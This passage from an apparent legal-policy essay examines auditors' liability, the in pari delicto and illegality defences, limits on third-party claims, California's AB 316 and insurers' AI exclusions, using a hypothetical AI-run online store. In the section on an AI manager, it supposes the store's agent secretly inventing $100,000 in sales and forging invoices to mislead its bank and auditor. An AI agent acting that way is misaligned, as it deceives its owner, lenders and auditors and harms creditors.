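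Tax returns and compilations could work similarly. The accountant would set up the store's categories, limit which entries the agent may change, connect the bank's records directly to the books and decide how to handle unusual items. He would not have to approve every sale, just as an engineer does not draw every line. He would decide how to handle the $40,000 for samples before year-end because it exceeded a limit he had set. He would be allowed to do all this because neither job requires him to be independent of the client.

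For audits, the rule can apply only to the auditor's own work, because auditors must stay independent of the client's bookkeeping. Auditing standards already require the partner to supervise the audit and a second accountant to review it. BF Borgers ignored both requirements, so a stricter definition would not have stopped the firm. A limit on how many public companies each partner can audit might have stopped it, and would be easy to enforce because American audit firms must already report which partner led each public-company audit.

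Cost is the main obstacle elsewhere. If an accountant spent two hours a month supervising the store's books at $150 an hour, the owner would pay $3,600 a year instead of $900. Builders accept the cost of responsible charge because they can't get a permit without a seal, but the store's owner could switch to an unlicensed preparer or tax software. A rule like this would therefore help most with papers a company must have, such as court filings. It might drive small AI-run companies away from accountants altogether unless lenders or tax offices required the signature.

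## Who pays when the signature is wrong: Stone & Rolls and after

Lawsuits can hurt careless signers more than licensing boards do, because losing one case may cost a signer more than years of fees bring in. However, a company that sues its auditor for missing a fraud may lose because the law treats the fraud as the company's own. The best-known example is the English case of Stone & Rolls, a company that one man owned and ran.

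### How the auditors of Stone & Rolls escaped

The man, a Mr Stojevic, used the company to cheat banks with false documents about commodity trades that never took place. He replaced its auditor, a sole practitioner in Rotherhithe, London, with the larger firm Moore Stephens so that European banks would trust the company. By the time the fraud came out, Stone & Rolls had paid the money to others involved. One bank won damages of more than $94 million against the company and Stojevic, but neither could pay.

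The company's liquidators, whose job is to collect money for its creditors, sued Moore Stephens for missing the fraud. For the purposes of the argument, the firm admitted that it had been careless and that careful work would have ended the fraud sooner. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still stopped the claim before trial by three votes to two in *Moore Stephens (a firm) v Stone Rolls Ltd* (2009).

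English courts do not help claimants recover for the consequences of their own illegal conduct. Moore Stephens could rely on this defence only if Stojevic's fraud counted as the company's. A company has no mind, so the law uses rules of attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. A dishonest decision by the board normally counts, while a warehouse worker's theft from the company does not.

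The liquidators relied on an old principle that a company does not know about a fraud against itself merely because the fraudster knows. Moore Stephens replied that Stojevic had defrauded the banks, not the company. The liquidators also argued that catching fraud was the "very thing" the auditors had to do, so the fraud could not excuse them. The trial judge accepted that argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected it.

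In the House of Lords, Lord Phillips reasoned that auditors owe their duty to the company for the benefit of its shareholders, and none to creditors. The duty therefore protected only Stojevic, who had committed the fraud. The banks could not have sued Moore Stephens themselves, and Lord Phillips thought it unfair to let them reach the same result through the liquidators. Lords Walker and Brown put more weight on the fact that no honest person owned or ran the company. Lord Mance, who dissented with Lord Scott, thought that the audit of an insolvent company should also protect its creditors.

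### How later courts narrowed the case

The same defence failed six years later in the UK Supreme Court in *Jetivia SA and another v Bilta (UK) Limited (in liquidation) and others* (2015), usually called *Bilta v Nazir*. Bilta's two directors, one of whom owned all its shares, had allegedly used it to trade carbon credits in a tax fraud that left it owing more than £38 million in value-added tax. Its liquidators sued the directors and a Swiss company that had allegedly helped them. The Swiss company and its chief executive argued that the fraud was Bilta's own.

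All seven judges held that directors who harm a company cannot defeat its claim against them by treating their own dishonesty as the company's. Most of the judges also held that attribution depends on the purpose of the claim. Brick Court Chambers' *Stone & Rolls shelved* (2015) explains that a sole owner's fraud counts as the company's when a victim sues the company, but not when the company sues its directors.

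Lord Neuberger wanted lawyers to put *Stone & Rolls* aside, marked "not to be looked at again". He kept two points from it, that the defence fails if the company has innocent shareholders or directors and that it sometimes succeeds if there are none. He left open whether the defence protects the auditor of a company that was already insolvent at the time of the audit.

In 2019 the Supreme Court went further in *Singularis v Daiwa*. A company's dominant owner had fraudulently made its bank pay out about $204 million of the company's money. The court refused to treat his fraud as the company's, but reduced the bank's liability by 25 percent for the company's own fault. English auditors can still argue about what their duty covers, but a court is now unlikely to dismiss a claim merely because one dishonest person ran the client.

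### New York and New Jersey

American courts recognise a similar defence, called *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"). New York interprets it most generously, as Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Court of Appeals Reaffirms In Pari Delicto Defense* (2010) describes. In *Kirschner v KPMG* (2010), a trust set up after the broker Refco went bankrupt sued Refco's auditor, lawyers and investment banks, alleging that they had helped managers make the company look healthier than it was.

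New York's highest court ruled against the trust by four votes to three. Managers' fraud counts as the company's unless they have totally abandoned its interests, for example by looting it. Under this test, a fraud that keeps a company in business for another year benefits the company, even if its discovery later causes a bankruptcy. The majority thought companies were best placed to police their own managers. It also doubted that the innocent creditors of a fraudulent company should take priority over the innocent partners and staff of an audit firm. The defence applies even if the outside professionals knowingly took part in the fraud, and the dissenters warned that the ruling "effectively immunizes" those professionals, JD Supra reports.

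The New Jersey Supreme Court had taken the opposite course in *NCP Litigation Trust v. KPMG LLP* (2006). Two officers of a medical software company had inflated its revenue for years. A trust for the shareholders alleged that KPMG could have discovered part of the fraud by checking the bank records, because a $3.5 million cheque had never reached the account. The court let the trust sue on behalf of shareholders who had not joined in the fraud and whose role did not give them reason to know of it. A jury would divide the blame, so if shareholders lost $10 million and the jury put 30 percent of the fault on the auditor, the auditor would owe $3 million, compared with nothing in New York.

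One dissenting judge in New Jersey would have required something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness. That standard would protect an auditor who made an honest mistake, but not one who copied last year's working papers, as BF Borgers did.

### If the manager had been an AI agent

No reported case applies these rules to a company that an AI agent managed, so the arguments on both sides are inferences. Suppose the online store's agent invents $100,000 in sales, without the owner's knowledge, to stop the bank from calling in its loan. The auditor carelessly misses the false sales, and the store loses another $2 million before it fails. Its liquidator then sues the auditor.

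The auditor would argue that the agent made every ordinary business decision, so its acts were the store's acts. The store cannot enforce the contracts the agent made while disowning the invoices it forged. The agent was also trying to keep the store in business. New York's exception for looting would rarely apply to an AI agent, because it has no house or bank account of its own. On this view, the auditor would avoid liability, as Moore Stephens did.

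The liquidator would reply that the defence is for guilty claimants, and that software can't be guilty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Bilta*, Lord Mance wrote that a company "can only act through natural persons". The forged invoices would then be like a faulty machine's output, and the auditor would have to find a dishonest human behind them. Singapore's highest court took a related approach to trading software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), looking at what the programmer knew. But that software followed fixed rules, whereas nobody programmed the store's agent to forge invoices. If no human was dishonest, the claim survives, although the owner's failure to supervise might reduce the damages.

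Legal scholars disagree about which picture fits better. Arbel and colleagues quote a warning that "little is gained" by pretending that robots have intentions, but they argue that AI agents already pursue goals of their own. They think the law should discourage harmful conduct by taking money from the companies the agents run. Denying the store damages would be one way to do this. But once the store is insolvent, any damages would go to its creditors, so withholding the money would no longer influence the agent.

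In England and New Jersey, the liquidator probably has the better case even if the agent's fraud counts as the store's, because the owner is an innocent shareholder. In New York, the result would depend on whether a judge accepts software as the company's mind. The auditor has a good policy argument there, because a win for the liquidator would let a company improve its legal position by replacing a dishonest finance chief with software that does the same things. But if the auditor won, auditors would have least to fear from the clients that most need checking, those whose agents control everything.

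The answer could change if the owner told the agent to deceive the bank, because his fraud would count and the auditor could use the defence much as in *Stone & Rolls*. If the company had no human owner, there would be no innocent shareholder to protect, and the liquidator would need a court to accept Lord Mance's view that audits can also protect creditors.

A statute could also help the auditor's defence. Delaware's draft would presume that the company knows whatever its agent knows, and the auditor could use that presumption to show that the company had a guilty mind, which the liquidator denies. The drafters probably wanted to help people whom the company harms, and a court that followed *Bilta* could limit the presumption to claims by those people. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding that the presumption does not protect a professional hired to check the agent's records.

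### Who can sue the auditor directly

A creditor that cannot recover through the company may try to sue the auditor directly. *Cast Art Industries, LLC v. KPMG LLP*, a later New Jersey case, describes three American tests for such claims. The strictest requires a close relationship with the auditor, the second covers users the auditor knew about, and the broadest covers anyone who might foreseeably receive the accounts.

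The strictest test comes from *Ultramares v Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had given a rubber importer 32 signed copies of its balance sheet without knowing who would see them. A lender relied on one and lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make careless auditors liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let the lender sue for fraud, because an auditor who claims to know that accounts are correct, without any real basis, may be dishonest. A signer who rubber-stamps accounts without checking anything therefore has a weaker defence against a fraud claim than one who checks them badly.

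Many other states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which lets a limited group of expected users sue. New Jersey allowed claims by all foreseeable users in 1983 but narrowed this by statute in 1995. New Jersey law is generous to shareholders who sue through the company, but not to outsiders.

English law is also cautious about extending auditors' liability. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor had bought a company after reading its audited accounts, which allegedly showed a profit instead of a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty, because the law requires the annual audit so that shareholders as a group can supervise the directors.

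Section 11 of the US Securities Act is much harsher on auditors. If a company registers securities for public sale and the audited accounts in its registration statement contain a material falsehood, buyers of those securities can sue the auditor who agreed to the use of those accounts. They don't have to prove that the auditor was careless or, usually, that they read the accounts. The auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts.

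The table shows how these rules apply to the store's bank, which asked for the audit before making its loan, and to a supplier that later received a copy of the accounts from the agent.

| Rule | Who can sue over a careless audit | The store's bank | The supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares*, as New York now applies it | The client, and outsiders with whom the auditor dealt almost as closely | Only if the auditor dealt with it over the loan | No |
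| Section 552 | A limited group that the auditor knew would use the accounts for a particular kind of deal | Yes | Probably not |
| Foreseeable users (New Jersey, 1983 to 1995) | Anyone whom the auditor should have expected to receive and rely on the accounts | Yes | Probably |
| *Caparo* | The company, and outsiders whose specific reliance the auditor knew about and accepted | Probably, unless the auditor disclaimed responsibility | No |
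| Section 11 | Buyers of registered securities | No | No |

Cardozo's worry about an unlimited class of users applies more strongly to an AI-run company, because an agent could email the accounts to 3,000 suppliers in a minute. Auditors can limit this risk by naming the permitted readers in the report, as many already do.

None of these rules helps a customer whom the store's heater burned, because that customer never relied on the accounts.

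### What California's AB 316 changes

The customer would normally sue the store. In California, a law called AB 316 bars the store from arguing that its agent caused the harm on its own. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the store could still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

The law probably changes few results. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports no known case in which a defendant won with this defence. Its main example of a failed attempt is Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to a passenger whom the chatbot had wrongly promised a discount. Business groups feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and legislators amended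 it in September 2025 to keep that evidence admissible.

The burned customer still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the store's limited liability still protects the owner unless he was at fault himself. AB 316 creates no new duty for accountants or lawyers. The law would matter to an audit firm whose own AI overlooked the false invoices, because the firm could not blame its software. If the client's agent deceived the firm, the firm could probably still argue that the client was partly at fault.

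AB 316 also restricts only defendants. When the liquidator sues the auditor, the store is the claimant, so the liquidator could still argue that the agent's fraud was not the store's.

### When carelessness pays

As with the Hanna firm's lawsuits, carelessness can cost an auditor less than checking. Suppose an accountant charges $20,000 for an audit and can save $15,000 by skipping most of the work. Skipping it adds a 1 percent chance of a $1 million payout. The expected cost is

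0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Being careless leaves the accountant $5,000 better off on average. Careful work would be cheaper only if the chance of a payout exceeded 1.5 percent.

These figures are hypothetical, but they resemble the general pattern of claims. According to the Journal of Accountancy, audit claims are relatively infrequent but "exceptionally expensive". Accounting Today's *Financial statement services make for big claims* reports that 56 percent of the claims at CAMICO, which insures accountants, came from tax work, while the largest claims in dollars came from work on financial statements.

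The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. It assumes that the accountant pays the first $50,000 of any claim before the insurance applies, and that the licence is worth $2 million in future income.

| Situation | Expected cost of skipping the work | Average gain from skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, 1 percent chance of a payout | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| No insurance, 2 percent chance | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
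| No insurance, 1 percent chance, but the accountant owns only $300,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Insurance, 1 percent chance | $500 | $14,500 |
| The same, and half of payouts also cost the licence | $10,500 | $4,500 |
| The same, and every payout costs the licence | $20,500 | −$5,500 |

Insurance ensures that the victim gets paid but removes most of the accountant's incentive to be careful. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by raising premiums after a claim or by inspecting the firm's work before they offer a policy. Losing the licence has the largest effect in the table, but only if a payout reliably leads to it.

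The chance of a payout is also much lower than the chance of harm. Suppose skipping the work raises the chance of a $1 million loss by four percentage points, but the accountant pays for only one such loss in four. The other losses may go unnoticed or fall on people who cannot sue. Other people bear an expected loss of $30,000 so that the accountant can save $15,000. Whenever a court accepts the *Kirschner* defence or limits who may sue, it makes a payout less likely and skipping the work more profitable.

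### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Accountants who serve AI-run companies may not be able to count on their insurance. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professionals' mistakes. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion, which applies to losses "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that someone else produced with AI. An auditor who accepted a delivery note forged by the store's agent would have made that mistake.

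The auditor could still contest the exclusion. Jones Day, which advises policyholders, points out that courts read exclusions narrowly. The auditor might argue that the loss came from not calling the delivery company, which is an ordinary human failure.

The store's own insurance could have gaps too. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Two of them exclude injuries and property damage. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes any machine-based model able to create text or code, which would cover nearly all of today's agents. If the agent wrote the heater's safety instructions, the insurer might refuse to pay the burned customer.

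It is unclear how widely insurers use these exclusions. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In early August, *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) described insurers as rapidly adding AI exclusions to renewals, including renewals of errors and omissions policies. *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* (Maschke, Nelson and Simek) gives lawyers a similar warning about several kinds of policy, but found that cyber insurers were mostly not adding exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that market pressure might make some insurers charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. Lam argued that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all.

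An insurance exclusion doesn't necessarily make accountants more careful. In the example, an accountant with $300,000 and no valid insurance has an expected payout of $3,000. If the accountant also loses their licence in half of the cases where they pay out, the expected loss rises to $13,000, which is still $2,000 less than the cost of doing the work. The creditor would recover at most $300,000 instead of $1 million. A wealthier firm has more to lose, so it might turn AI-run companies away, or take them on only if it can get records directly from their banks and suppliers.

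### Strict liability or more transparency

A legislature could make carelessness unprofitable by holding auditors strictly liable for a client's fraud, however carefully they had worked. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, proposed a version of this in 2001. Coffee later proposed another, which capped liability at a multiple of the fees the client had paid.

Strict liability would suit AI-run companies in one respect. A creditor who has to prove carelessness may need experts to work out what the auditor should have noticed in millions of log entries. Under strict liability, the creditor would only have to prove that the accounts were false and caused the loss. The auditor, who knows most about the available checks, would decide which ones were worth their cost.

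Suppose the chance of a $1 million loss is 1 percent after careful work and 5 percent after careless work. If auditors always had to pay for the loss, skipping the work to save $15,000 would no longer be worthwhile, because it would raise their expected bill from $10,000 to $50,000. But careful auditors would also have to raise their fee from $20,000 to about $30,000 to cover the remaining risk, and some companies that don't legally need an audit would drop it.

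A liability cap makes the audit more affordable but can defeat its purpose. In this example, with a cap of ten times the fee, or $200,000, skipping the work would raise the auditor's expected bill only from $2,000 to $10,000, so the auditor would again save money by skipping it. The cap would have to exceed $375,000, almost 19 times the fee, to remove that incentive.

Langenbucher rejects strict liability for "AI-gatekeepers", the firms that help companies show that they comply with AI regulation. Her reasons include unsettled standards, the newcomers' lack of reputation, and a gap in expectations. The public may think a certificate covers the whole AI system when the certifier examined only one narrow issue. Firms facing claims over everything else would protect themselves with excessive, inefficient checks. She also notes that AI compliance has no established equivalent of the independent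 auditor. Some firms mainly give advice, so clients don't expect them to be independent.

These objections are convincing for someone who certifies that an agent is safe or fair, but weaker for an auditor, who can ask customers to confirm that the store sold $20 million of goods. A better objection to strict liability for audits is that auditors might refuse AI-run clients or charge them more than they can afford. That risk matters less for listed companies, which must have an audit anyway, than for companies like the store.

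Langenbucher proposes transparency and governance rules instead. AI-gatekeepers would publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client a short certificate or score. This would keep clients' secrets while letting outsiders compare the methods. A similar rule for accountants could require each firm to publish how many AI-run clients it has, how many hours it spends on each and how often it contacts their banks. A bank could then reject a report before lending if it saw that the accountant spent two hours on each audit. Someone would need to inspect these figures occasionally, because a firm that invents working papers could also lie about its hours.

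Her governance rules would require AI-gatekeepers to be accredited and independent, and would create a body inside the client, like an audit committee, to deal with them. A listed distributor could set one up easily. The store has only its owner and its agent, so it would have to pay an outsider to do the job. That person would need access to the agent's logs and the authority to replace the auditor.
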